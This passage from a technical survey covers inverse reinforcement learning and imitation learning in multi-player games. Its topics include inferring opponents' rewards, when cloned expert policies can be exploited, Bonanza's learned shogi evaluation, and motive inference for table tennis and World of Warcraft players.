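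The defender can't use Bayes' rule in this way without knowing the attacker's policy π. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an auxiliary game in which the attacker picks θ and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender's equilibrium policy in that game is also an equilibrium policy in the original game. It depends on the state and the list of bonuses, which the defender can update from the attacker's actions and the new states alone. Because beliefs and bonuses vary continuously, the algorithm solves linear programs at a limited number of points and interpolates between them.

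The experiment simulated attacks on computer networks, in which the attacker tried to gain access step by step while the defender chose which steps to block. It used 20 random networks of each size, from 8 to 64 states, with ten possible aims for the attacker. Attackers earned less against this defender than against one that used earlier multi-agent IRL, which assumes that the aim inferred from past play still holds. Zhang and colleagues think this is because an attacker eventually has to pursue its aim and can no longer hide it. The defender knew everything except which of the ten aims was the true one, so the result is little evidence about attackers whose aims aren't on the list.

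### Learning during play when interests partly coincide

Interactive IRL also covers players who aren't opponents. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), a learner and an expert share a reward that only the expert knows, and the learner's policy shapes the environment in which the expert acts. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the two players' rewards to be related in any way, as with a car and a pedestrian at a crossing.

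The method has two nested loops. The inner loop plays against the expert and adjusts an estimate of the expert's reward to make the recorded play more probable. The outer loop adjusts a model of the learner's reward so that the policies computed from both models earn the learner more of its true reward. The learner can already observe its reward, but modeling it ensures that the two policies together form a solution of some game. Estimating the outer loop's gradient requires knowing how the inner loop's answer would change when the learner's reward model changes. The algorithm approximates the gradient by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction and its opposite, instead of testing each parameter separately.

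Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K outer steps. The method therefore approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, but it may not find the best policy or the true reward. The table shows the learner's total reward in four simulated tasks. The cooperative method assumes both players want the same thing, and the passive method learns from demonstrations recorded before the learner began to adapt.

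| Task | Both rewards known | Mao and colleagues | Cooperative method | Passive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a target from an adversary | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft, two allies | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Robot navigating near a human | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

The new method comes within about 5% of play with known rewards in every task. But in the first task, the two weaker methods earn more than a learner who knows both rewards. The researchers computed both players' policies from the learned rewards and tested them against each other, so the learner faced its own model of the adversary, which can be easier to beat if the model is poor. These scores measure how closely the learned pair reproduces the original game. A test against the real adversary would better indicate how well the learner's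 policy works.

### Can a varied archive replace probing?

Someone with a fixed archive can't choose the opponents, but the archive may already contain games against many of them. When the game is reduced to a one-agent problem, each opponent with a fixed policy amounts to a different environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the one-agent problem where experts pursue the same reward under different transition probabilities.

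*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible loss in a new environment into two parts. The first part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from components of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the recorded ones, so more demonstrations from the recorded environments can't reduce it. For Ana, the difference between L's two payments is such a component if every recorded leader mixed the rows equally.

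They tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method trained on 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied sets, all ten environments differed from each other about equally, while the unevenly varied sets contained some near-duplicates and some outliers.

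| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice reduced the loss by about a third in the unevenly varied sets but added little in the evenly varied ones, where nearly all the improvement came from variety. A reward inferred from only one environment did worse in new environments than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour. IRL's supposed advantage when the game changes therefore depends on having seen enough variety beforehand.

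In another test, with 100 mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. Most people compiling an archive of good play would leave such examples out.

Having many opponents doesn't help if they all play alike. Suppose half of Ana's recorded rounds are against a leader who picks row 1 half the time, and the rest are against one who picks it 60% of the time. These records determine both of L's payments, but estimating the payment in row 1 to a given accuracy takes about 65 times as many rounds as it would if Ana faced a leader who always plays row 1. With opponents who differ more, a few may be enough. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes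 a method that learns an attacker's preferences from its responses to just three defender strategies, provided the attacker chooses every target often enough.

Recorded opponents also choose their policies to win, not to inform a later observer. If they all know that Ana likes L in row 1 and want her to pick L, they will play row 1 often and row 2 almost never. A new leader who wants her to pick R needs to know what she likes in row 2, but the archive will contain little evidence of it.

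Turn-based games are easier in this respect. If Ana could see the row before choosing, the observer would see her responses to both rows, even if the leader played each row equally often. A chess archive likewise shows how players respond to many different moves by the same opponent. But a new opponent, especially a program, may play moves that the recorded opponents avoided.

An archive has one advantage over live probing, which is that players in old games usually had no reason to mislead a future observer, although they may have been misleading their opponents. Gan and colleagues' attacker lies because the defender will act on the answers. But only new observations would reveal a change of aim like the thief's, so even a varied archive can't protect against it.

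An observer can check whether an archive covers a new opponent before inferring a reward. In Villin and colleagues' model, the reward components that an environment can reveal don't depend on what the reward is, so the observer can make this check by comparing the recorded environments with the new one. In a game, this comparison requires the policies of the recorded opponents and of the new one. The observer can estimate the recorded opponents' policies if the archive has enough games, but has to guess the new opponent's.

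## Does copying both players produce a strategy that is hard to exploit?

Suppose two experts have reached an equilibrium, and someone clones both of them from records of their games. If the clones predict the experts' moves well, they earn about as much against each other as the experts did. An opponent who plays differently from the experts may still beat the clones easily.

The value gap is the largest drop in any player's expected reward when the clones replace the experts. The Nash gap, as before, is the most any player could gain by deviating alone. Some papers add the players' gains instead of taking the largest, which at most doubles the Nash gap in a two-player game.

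The Nash gap and the value gap can differ. If the clone of Column plays the number game correctly but the clone of Row picks 1 half the time, the Nash gap is 1/6. The value gap is zero because Row still averages 2/3.

Accurate copying always keeps the value gap small. Let ε be the copying error, which is the difference between a clone's action probabilities and the expert's, added up over the actions and averaged over the states that the experts visit. *Matching Multiple Experts* gives the bound

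value gap ≤ nε / (1 − γ)²

for n players and rewards between −1 and 1. With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the value gap is at most 0.2. No bound of this kind holds for the Nash gap in every game.

Good results in matches don't guarantee a small Nash gap either. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports tests of programs from an annual poker competition, including the second and third best of 2016. An opponent who knew their strategies could win more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each of them, while a player who folds every hand loses only about 0.75. The developers of these programs solved simplified versions of poker instead of using imitation, but a clone could also do well in matches and still be easy to exploit.

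### A mistake in a state the experts never visit

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) constructs a game in which a perfect copy of everything in the records has a large Nash gap. The two players share all rewards and follow either a high road, with a reward of 1 per step, or a low road, with no reward.

At the start, both experts choose action 1, which leads to the low road. If player 1 alone switches to action 2, play reaches a side state, where both experts would choose action 3. From there, play goes to the high road if player 1 chooses 2 and player 2 chooses 1, but to the low road if either chooses 3. Player 1 therefore can't reach the high road alone, and the experts are at an equilibrium, though a poor one.

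The clones do what the experts do in every state on the low road. They have no data about the side state, where both happen to choose action 1. Player 1 can therefore reach the high road by switching to action 2 twice. This gains H − 2 in a game of H steps, so the Nash gap grows linearly with the length of the game, even though the clones visit the same states and take the same actions as the experts.

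*Matching Multiple Experts* adapts the example to discounted rewards and finds a gap of 1/(1 − γ) − 1, or 9 when γ = 0.9. That version also gives a reward of 1 in the side state, so player 1 could gain a little against the experts by going there. Setting that reward to zero, as Tang and colleagues do, restores the equilibrium and leaves a gap of 8.1.

More records of the same experts don't help. The experts always take the low road and reach the side state with probability zero, so even with a million more games, every policy for the side state would fit the records equally well.

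Inferring a reward doesn't solve the problem either. In one-agent problems, IRL has an advantage over cloning because the learner practises in a simulator and sees where its own mistakes lead. With two players, the learner can practise in the side state but has no expert behaviour there to compare itself with. Tang and colleagues proved that cloning and IRL have the same worst-case guarantee, a gap of order

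εuH / β

where β is the probability of the rarest state in the experts' play and u is the most that one wrong choice can cost. The bound is infinite if the experts never visit some state, and 1/β can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

A single agent doesn't face this difficulty, because a good copy stays in the states the expert's records cover and no other player can force it out of them. Its value gap and its loss from not playing the best policy differ only by the expert's own loss, so matching the expert's score is enough.

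### When accurate copying is enough

If the experts visit every state with positive probability, clones that exactly match how often the experts visit each state and take each action there are identical to the experts. Matching only the state visits isn't enough. *Matching Multiple Experts* describes a three-state cooperative game in which the experts average a reward of 2/3 per step, while a pair of clones that visits each state as often as the experts do gets −1.

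Accurate copying also produces a strategy that is hard to exploit when each expert's policy is a best response to everything the other player might do. No deviation can then beat the expert's own policy, and the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)², twice the bound on the value gap. Few competitive games meet this condition, and even in tic-tac-toe, a minimax player misses chances against a random opponent.

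*Matching Multiple Experts* extends the result to games in which best responses change only gradually. Let δ(ε) be the most that a player's best response can differ from its expert's policy when the other player's copying error is at most ε. The bound becomes

Nash gap ≤ (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1 − γ)²

In the number game, this bound is useless. If the clone of Column picks 1 in 34% of rounds instead of a third, Row's best response changes from picking each number equally often to always picking 1. With the payments halved to fit the theorem and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 139, but the actual gap is only about 0.07 because Row gains very little from the change. Softmax players respond more smoothly, so the bound is more informative for them.

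### Opponents who leave the recorded path

In the game with two roads, both players would benefit from the deviation, so the Nash gap measures a missed opportunity. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain from deviating is the other player's loss.

Suppose Column can pay Row 0.6 to skip the number game. Playing against an expert Row costs Column 2/3 on average, so an expert Column always pays to skip, and the records contain no rounds of the number game. A clone of Row that picks at random when it has no data will pick 1 half the time. Column can then play the game, always pick 2 and pay only 1/2 on average. If the clone always picked 1, Column would pay nothing by picking 2. Row is safe only if its clone picks 1 between 30% and 40% of the time.

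Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many games cloning needs in zero-sum games with S states and at most A actions per player. With N recorded games, the sum of the two players' possible gains is at most

C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(S × A × ln²(2S/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The coefficient C measures coverage. For each state, it compares how often play gets there when one player best-responds to a clone and the other plays like the expert with how often the experts' own games get there. C is the sum of the largest such ratio for each player. If a best responder reaches a state in half of all games but the records contain it in only one game out of 1,000, the ratio is about 500.

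The guarantee is weak even with perfect coverage. For the 800-state soccer game with six actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 1.3 trillion recorded games to bring the bound down to 1, though far fewer may be enough in practice. Freihaut and colleagues proved that if a best response to an expert can lead to unrecorded states, there are games in which every method that uses only the records leaves a gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), however many games are recorded and even if the learner knows all the transition probabilities.

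The skipping game has this problem if the fee is exactly 2/3. Column then loses nothing by playing the number game against an expert Row, but the records still contain no examples of that game being played. With a fee of 0.6, playing is a mistake against an expert Row, so a best responder to the experts never leaves the recorded path. The first paper left open whether some method could learn safely from the records in that case.

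Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, showed that no method of copying both players can, in general, produce a strategy that is hard to exploit. Their proof uses a three-state game with the same structure as the skipping game. One player chooses between an ending worth 0 and a version of matching pennies worth 1 to the other player. The researchers call choosing matching pennies an irrational deviation because an equilibrium player would punish it. A clone may fail to punish it because the experts never play matching pennies.

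The records therefore have to cover every state that a best responder to any policy could reach against an expert. Let C_max be the largest ratio over all these policies. In the worst case, any method that uses only the records needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² games to reach a Nash gap of ε, and cloning needs at most on the order of C_max²/ε². So no such method can improve on cloning's 1/ε² rate, although one might need fewer games when coverage is poor.

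### Learning from rewards as well as moves

A clone learns only from moves, but the learner in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) also sees the rewards, so it can look for an equilibrium instead of copying one. The recorded players don't have to be experts, but the records have to cover what happens when either player deviates in any way from an equilibrium while the other follows it.

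Their example is a one-shot game in which the agent receives the amount in the table from the opponent:

| | Opponent picks 1 | Opponent picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Agent picks 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The records contain many rounds of three of the action combinations, but none in which the agent picks 2 and the opponent picks 1. Both players should pick 1 if the missing combination has a payoff of 0, and both should pick 2 if its payoff is 1. In either case, one player can reach the missing combination by deviating from equilibrium. Whatever policies the learner chooses, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

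Cui and Du note that the example also works when the players take turns. In chess, a sacrifice may have succeeded every time someone tried it, but a reply that nobody has tried could refute it. The learner can't tell from results alone whether to play the sacrifice.

When the records do cover all one-sided deviations, their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. It uses pessimistic estimates for both players, so neither relies on a move that looks good only because the data are thin. It doesn't need records of both players deviating at once, because checking an equilibrium only requires testing each player's alternatives against the other's equilibrium policy.

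### Do archives contain the right games?

Nobody appears to have measured how well a real archive covers deviations by one player. Complete coverage is impossible for chess. With about 30 legal moves per turn, a player can choose among 30⁷, or about 22 billion, sequences of seven moves against a fixed opponent. Many of these sequences lead to the same positions, but Lichess has only about 7 billion rated standard games, and seven moves barely reach the middlegame.

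Expert games are especially likely to lack the deviations that a clone needs in its training data, because strong players rarely make bad moves. Weaker players do make them, and *Matching Multiple Experts* suggests adding suboptimal games to the expert ones but doesn't test the idea.

Which of these games are useful depends on the method. A clone must learn how an expert answers bad moves, so it should train on games between a strong player and a weak one and copy only the strong player's moves. Two beginners might reach the same positions, but a clone trained on their games would learn a beginner's answers. Cui and Du's learner could also use the beginners' games, because it evaluates moves by their rewards.

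Even if an archive contains the right kind of game, it may contain too few. Suppose a weak Column forgets to skip the number game once in 1,000 games against an expert Row. A clone needs about 550 rounds of the number game to have a 95% chance of picking 1 between 30% and 40% of the time, so it needs about 550,000 recorded games. Online sites also tend to pair players of similar strength, so lopsided games are less common than the size of the archive suggests.

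Weak players make typical human mistakes. An opponent trained to beat a clone can try any move, including ones no person would consider, and the clone may be weakest against those.

Records of several equilibria can also improve coverage, but this may not be enough to make the clones hard to exploit. Freihaut and colleagues tested cloning on a 3 × 3 grid where two players race to a corner and the winner takes 1 from the loser. Clones of experts who mixed several equilibria had a smaller Nash gap than clones of experts who followed just one, but in both cases the gap stopped shrinking as the data grew.

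### Asking the expert

Experts who are available can say what they would do in states their own games never reach. Tang and colleagues proposed an algorithm called BLADES that plays out every possible deviation from the current copy, collects the experts' choices in the resulting states, and retrains the copy on all of those choices. Their other algorithm, MALICE, uses only existing records and gives more weight to states that deviations would make more common, so it still requires the experts to have visited every state.

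Both algorithms achieve a gap of order εuH, without the factor of 1/β, where ε now measures the copying error in the states that deviations reach. But trying every deviation takes far too long, because a player with three actions in each of just 20 states has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies to switch to.

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid going through the whole list. MAIL-BRO assumes the learner has an oracle that computes a best response to the current clone. The best responder plays against the clone, and the learner asks the expert about the states they reach and adjusts the clone. MURMAIL replaces the oracle with an opponent trained to steer play towards states where the clone and the expert disagree most.

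The algorithm in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, MAIL-WARM, does its exploring before any cloning:

1. For each state and each step of the game, train one player to reach that state at that step while the other follows the expert's policy.
2. Play games with a random selection of these exploring policies and record what the expert does.
3. Clone the expert from these records.
4. Repeat with the players' roles reversed.

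The exploring player ignores the game's real rewards, so the learner doesn't need to know them. Halving the target Nash gap takes about 4 times as many queries with MAIL-WARM, 16 times as many with MAIL-BRO and 256 times as many with MURMAIL. None of these guarantees depends on what the experts' own games cover.

On the 3 × 3 grid, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both kept reducing the gap where plain cloning had stalled, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. But the bound on MAIL-WARM's queries grows with the cube of the number of states and the seventh power of the number of steps. For 72 states, four actions and ten steps, the bound without constants and logarithms is about 2.4 × 10¹⁴/ε² queries, so it is little help in estimating how many an actual game would take.

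### Similar positions instead of identical ones

These results treat each state as unrelated to the others. With suitable features, a clone could apply what it has learned to states that aren't in the records. For example, a tic-tac-toe clone that has learned to score blocking moves highly will also block on a board it hasn't seen.

Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, worked out when this is enough. They study linear Markov games, in which each player's expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features when the other player follows the expert's policy. Coverage then depends on features instead of states, so a deviation can lead to unrecorded states without causing trouble if the recorded games contain enough variation in the features it produces. The resulting coefficient never exceeds C_max and can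 be finite when C_max is infinite.

The features still have to describe the game. If every state and action had the same features, the coefficient would take its lowest possible value, but the clone would treat every position alike.

Viano and colleagues tried cloning with three sets of features on the same 3 × 3 grid. With a separate feature for each state and action, or with 80 features describing how states relate to each other, the clones fitted the training data perfectly but still had a large Nash gap. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that a clone is hard to exploit. With 262 features from a linear neural network, the gap went to zero.

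They also developed a query method for linear games, in which the exploring player looks for unfamiliar features instead of visiting every state in turn. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the number of states. This method brought the gap close to zero even with the two feature sets with which plain cloning had failed.

A neural-network version was tested on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, with perfect solvers answering the queries. In tic-tac-toe, plain cloning again left a large Nash gap, and the query method removed it. Connect Four is too large to calculate the gap exactly, so the experiment measured how often each clone won as the first player, who can force a win with perfect play.

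| Opponent | Plain cloning | Cloning with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to the clone | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

In Connect Four, as in chess, the players take turns and see the whole board, so the clones' weakness has nothing to do with randomising. The plain clone learned from a perfect player but won only about half its games against the weakest opponent. This is probably because perfect players never show how to exploit a serious mistake by the other side. Human archives contain more mistakes, so a clone of human players might cope better with weak opponents. Queries helped against every opponent, but an opponent trained to beat the improved clone still kept it from winning in 79% of games.

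## What is left to infer when the rules already name the winner?

The rules of chess determine which final positions are wins, losses and draws. Scoring these 1, 0 and ½ gives a complete reward function, so nobody needs to infer one from recorded games. The rules also determine which position follows each move, so a player could in principle use the rules alone to find the best move in every position, working backwards from the final ones.

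In practice, these games have far too many positions to calculate the value of each one from the final results. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, puts the number at about 10⁴⁷ for chess, 10⁷¹ for shogi (Japanese chess, where players can return captured pieces to the board as their own) and 10¹⁷¹ for Go. So a player who knows the reward for each final result still doesn't know the value of a position forty moves earlier. Players may also care about more than the score, and a position's value to them depends on how they would continue from it.

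### The reward of a shorter game

Chess programs traditionally look only a few moves ahead. A minimax search assumes that the program picks the moves with the highest scores and the opponent picks those with the lowest, and an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the evaluation function substitutes for the exact value of continuing the game.

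Stopping the search early turns chess into a shorter game, in which each player tries to reach a favourable position within a few moves. The reward in that game is the evaluation function, which the rules of chess don't specify, so there is still something to infer. Igami describes Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as playing such a game against a copy of itself with the same evaluation function.

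Deep Blue's evaluation was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. IBM's engineers set its 8,150 weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Another way to find such weights is to infer them from recorded games, because an expert presumably chooses the move they think leads to the best position.

Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, applied this idea to backgammon. In comparison training, a neural network receives two of the options open to the expert and learns to predict which one the expert preferred. Tesauro showed how to build the network so that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it always ranks A above C. Tesauro later adapted the method to chess by comparing positions at the end of a search, but adjusted fewer than 200 weights.

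### Forty million weights for shogi

Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, extended comparison training to more than forty million weights. They used it in Bonanza, a shogi program that Hoki had begun developing in 2004. For a recorded position p, let d be the expert's move, m any other legal move, and s(p, m) the score that a minimax search gives to the position after m. The main part of their loss is

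the sum over all positions p and rejected moves m of T(s(p, d) − s(p, m)), where T(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(ax))

In their experiments, a was 0.0273. A comparison therefore adds 0.5 to the loss if the two moves have equal scores, about 0.06 if the expert's move is 100 points ahead, and about 0.94 if it is 100 points behind. For scale, a pawn was worth 122 points when they fitted only the piece values. T(x) is also the probability that a softmax player with β = a would pick the rejected move if choosing only between these two.

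The logistic regression of Tossou and Dimitrakakis's policy-optimality model also raises the scores of recorded moves relative to the alternatives, but here a search comes between the weights and the scores. The method repeats three steps:

1. For every legal move in every recorded position, run a shallow search with the current weights and note the position at the end of the best line. The search looks one move ahead and then follows captures until the position is quiet.
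2. Calculate how the loss would change with each weight, assuming that the best lines stay the same.
3. Change each weight by one point, up or down, in whichever direction reduces the loss.

The searches take most of the time, so Hoki and Kaneko ran the second and third steps 32 times before searching again. They changed each weight by the same amount because some features are so much rarer than others that the slopes of the loss differ by a factor of more than ten million. Changes proportional to the slope would hardly have moved the weights of the rare features.

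The experiment used 48,566 games from well-known tournaments, most of them between professionals, with 1,000 kept for testing. The rest contained about 4.5 million different recorded decisions, with an average of 82 rejected moves each, which gave 368 million comparisons. Most of the weights scored the placement of a king and two other pieces. There were more weights than decisions, so the program could easily have memorised the training games. To prevent this, a penalty pushed unhelpful weights towards zero, and about 96% of all weights ended up at exactly zero. Without the penalty, agreement with the test games began to fall after about 50 rounds of searching.

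With all the features, the program's shallow search picked the expert's move in 37% of the test positions. Hoki and Kaneko measured playing strength against a fixed version of GPS Shogi, a program whose developers had mostly tuned its evaluation by hand. With only the piece values and the features that pair a king with one other piece, training raised Bonanza's win rate from 11.2% to 59.4%, a gain of about 410 Elo points. Tesauro's comparison training, starting from the same weights, reached at most 19.5%, a gain of about 110 points. With added features for the placements of a king and two other pieces, Bonanza won 75% to 85% of its games against a version without them, at search depths from two to eight moves, although the training had used only shallow searches.

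Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006 with an earlier version of the method and again in 2013. Many competitors adopted the idea, and in the five championships before the paper appeared, no program with a purely handmade evaluation finished in the top five. In chess, where developers had spent decades on handmade evaluations, Hoki and Kaneko added about 39,000 learned weights to an existing program and found only moderate improvements.

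Game quality mattered, but less than one might expect. Hoki and Kaneko retrained the full evaluation on the same number of amateur games from an online site. Against the program trained on tournament games, those trained on the weakest amateurs' games won 33% of the time (a deficit of about 120 Elo points), and those trained on the strongest amateurs' games won 42% (about 55 points). However, the amateur versions started from weights already fitted to the tournament games, so they don't show how strong a program could become from amateur games alone.

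### An ordering without winning chances

Suppose an expert chooses move A over move B. One evaluation function gives A 20 points and B −80. Another gives A −300 and B −400. The difference is 100 in both cases, so the two evaluations have the same loss, yet A is roughly level under the first and nearly lost under the second. A third evaluation, with 500 for A and −500 for B, fits even better because its difference is larger. The expert's choice shows that A is better than B but not how likely either is to win. This is enough for choosing a move, but not for deciding whether to accept a draw, which depends on whether the position is worth more than half a point.

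If experts regularly give up a bishop to win a rook, the rook's weight has to be higher than the bishop's. This affects the score of every position with either piece, so the weights can extend the ordering from these comparisons to positions that nobody compared. But they still don't convert scores into probabilities, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every choice of move unchanged. When Hoki and Kaneko tried comparison training on the piece values, the values eventually kept growing together while their ratios stayed the same.

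Hoki and Kaneko's method avoids this growth by holding the sum of the thirteen piece values at 6,500. It also reverses the sign of the evaluation when the two sides swap places, so a symmetrical position scores zero. The scale and the zero point therefore come from the program's design, not from the games.

How often experts choose each move could in principle help estimate the size of the difference, as it does for softmax players. But Hoki and Kaneko count each combination of position and move only once. If 99 experts choose A and one chooses B, the comparison between A and B contributes T(x) + T(−x), which is always 1 and so doesn't affect the weights. Counting all 100 choices wouldn't give a sensible difference either, because 99T(x) + T(−x) keeps falling as x grows. A maximum-likelihood fit of the same two-way softmax model would give a difference of ln 99 / a, or about 168 points. Igami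 treats Bonanza's training as maximum-likelihood estimation, but the loss that Hoki and Kaneko published isn't a likelihood, so the match with the economists' method is only approximate.

Later programs learned their evaluations from the results of games they played against themselves. Igami recounts that from 2014 the developer of Ponanza, a shogi program named after Bonanza, used self-play to look for stronger weights than professional games had given. In 2017 Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, who held one of the two most prestigious titles in shogi. AlphaGo's developers trained a network to predict human moves and improved it through self-play. They then had it play itself to produce 30 million positions, each labelled with the eventual winner, and trained a second network to predict the winner from the position. The second network therefore gave a chance of winning and not just a ranking.

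AlphaZero learned chess without human games. Buchner (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, recalls that in 2008 the common view was that chess programs learned little from playing themselves. AlphaZero trained for nine hours, on about 44 million games against itself, and beat Stockfish, then the best chess program. With a known reward and enough computing power, expert records were no longer needed to build a strong evaluation function. But the winning chances that a program learns through self-play apply to games between copies of itself, and people may get quite different results from the same positions.

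### Players with other aims

A chess player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may turn down a promising but risky attack. This preference isn't in the rules of chess, but it might show in the player's moves. Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to look for such aims in other games.

Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recorded five beginners and two club players playing table tennis against the same skilled opponent. Each played a cooperative session, aimed at keeping the ball going, and two competitive games. The opponent returned the ball gently in the first game and also tried to win in the second. Cameras tracked both players and the ball, and the researchers chose rackets that prevented spin. Only one club player beat the opponent in the fully competitive game, winning 41 of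 75 rallies. That player's rallies served as the expert demonstrations.

The reward was a weighted sum of features of each stroke, such as where the ball landed, its speed and angle, and its distance from the opponent, plus a feature for winning or losing the rally. Muelling and colleagues had no simulator of human play, so they looked for weights that gave the expert's recorded strokes a higher total than the other players' strokes. They used several methods to do this, and winning the rally always received the highest weight.

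To see what else distinguished the expert, they left out the feature for winning and compared the average rewards from the remaining features. The table gives p-values for two of the methods. A low p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Feature of the stroke | Maximum-margin method | Relative-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Played against the opponent's direction of movement | 0.005 | 0.01 |
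| Part of the table where the ball landed | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Sideways angle | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Sideways distance from the opponent's racket | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Closeness to the opponent's elbow | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Speed | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Flatness of the bounce | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Muelling and colleagues suggest that the expert first drew the opponent to one side by playing wide to the backhand, then placed the ball far from the racket. This account fits the data, in which distance from the racket separated the expert from the other players much more clearly just before the end of a rally than on average. The paper also lists flat strokes among the key elements of the strategy, but the table gives little sign that these distinguished the expert. With ten features tested on so few players, even p-values just below 0.05 are weak evidence.

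One beginner had almost the same average reward as the expert but lost by 33 points to 17. Muelling and colleagues think this beginner may have chosen strokes well but executed them badly. If so, the inferred reward can separate judgement from technique, which the score can't.

However, the expert probably did not value wide backhand strokes for their own sake. They look like a way to win points against this opponent, so their weights serve the same purpose as Bonanza's weights for piece placement. The cooperative session is better evidence that the method can detect a different aim. The researchers had assigned the expert's aim, so they knew it in advance. When that aim was to keep the rally going, the average reward from the same features was clearly lower than in the competitive game.

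The online game World of Warcraft has no overall winner, and players choose their own goals. In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) studied three years of records that logged the locations of over 70,000 players every ten minutes. They defined five possible motives: advancing through the game's levels quickly, competing against other people, staying with the same guild (a lasting group of players), working in teams, and escaping into long and frequent sessions.

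For each motive, a neural network learned from the records the Q-values a player would have if that were their only motive. A linear program then found the mixture of the five motives that came closest to making every recorded choice the best available. For the whole community, the weights were 0.40 for advancement, 0.21 for relationships within the guild, 0.16 for teamwork, 0.12 for escapism and 0.10 for competition. Low-level players gave more weight to advancement than high-level players did. Priests, whose spells mostly help their companions, gave more weight to relationships, and warriors more to advancement.

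The mixture correctly predicted the area a player would choose next 56.5% of the time, compared with 45.9% for a model in which players cared only about advancement, so players of this game clearly do more than try to level up as fast as possible. A classifier that copied players' choices without inferring motives was right 31.0% of the time, although it was a fairly simple support vector machine, not a neural network.

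The exact weights mean less. Advancement is measured as speed relative to the average and competition as the number of visits to certain areas, so counting visits in tens would change the weights without changing anyone's behaviour. The method also adds up the values of five separate plans. If a player can spend the next hour either levelling up or helping a team, the sum can count that hour twice, once in the advancement plan and once in the teamwork plan.

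The weights also depend on more than what players want. Late in 2008, an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the inferred weight on advancement jumped. Players may have become more ambitious, or they may just have had ten new levels to gain. Wang and colleagues also concede that their model has trouble separating intentions from poor play. Someone who spends hundreds of hours on solo quests without advancing might enjoy the quests or might not know a faster way to level up. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player presents the same problem, but in this game even the usual assumption that players want to win is of little help.

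### A position is worth what its players can make of it

A player who only wants to win may still need to evaluate positions differently from a perfect player. Suppose one move leads to a forced win that requires five difficult moves in a row, and any slip loses. A second move leads to a simple position in which the player scores 0.6 points on average. Under perfect play, the first move is worth 1. A player who finds each difficult move with probability 0.8 would average only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and should choose the second. The first move is better only when that probability exceeds about 0.9.

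Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested this idea in chess. They compared Stockfish's estimate of a position's value under perfect play with the position's value when people of a given rating play on from it. To estimate the second value, they trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games, spread evenly over ratings from 400 to 2800. Given a position and a rating, the network predicts the next move and the result of the game.

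In the first test, the researchers replaced a single move in a human game. They used 100,000 positions at each of five ratings and compared three options: the move the person had played, Stockfish's choice, and the move with the highest predicted result under human play. The network then played both sides from each resulting position 64 times, imitating players of that rating. The move with the highest predicted result did best at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than two percentage points at a rating of 800 but only about 0.3 points at 2400, where players can better follow up a strong move.

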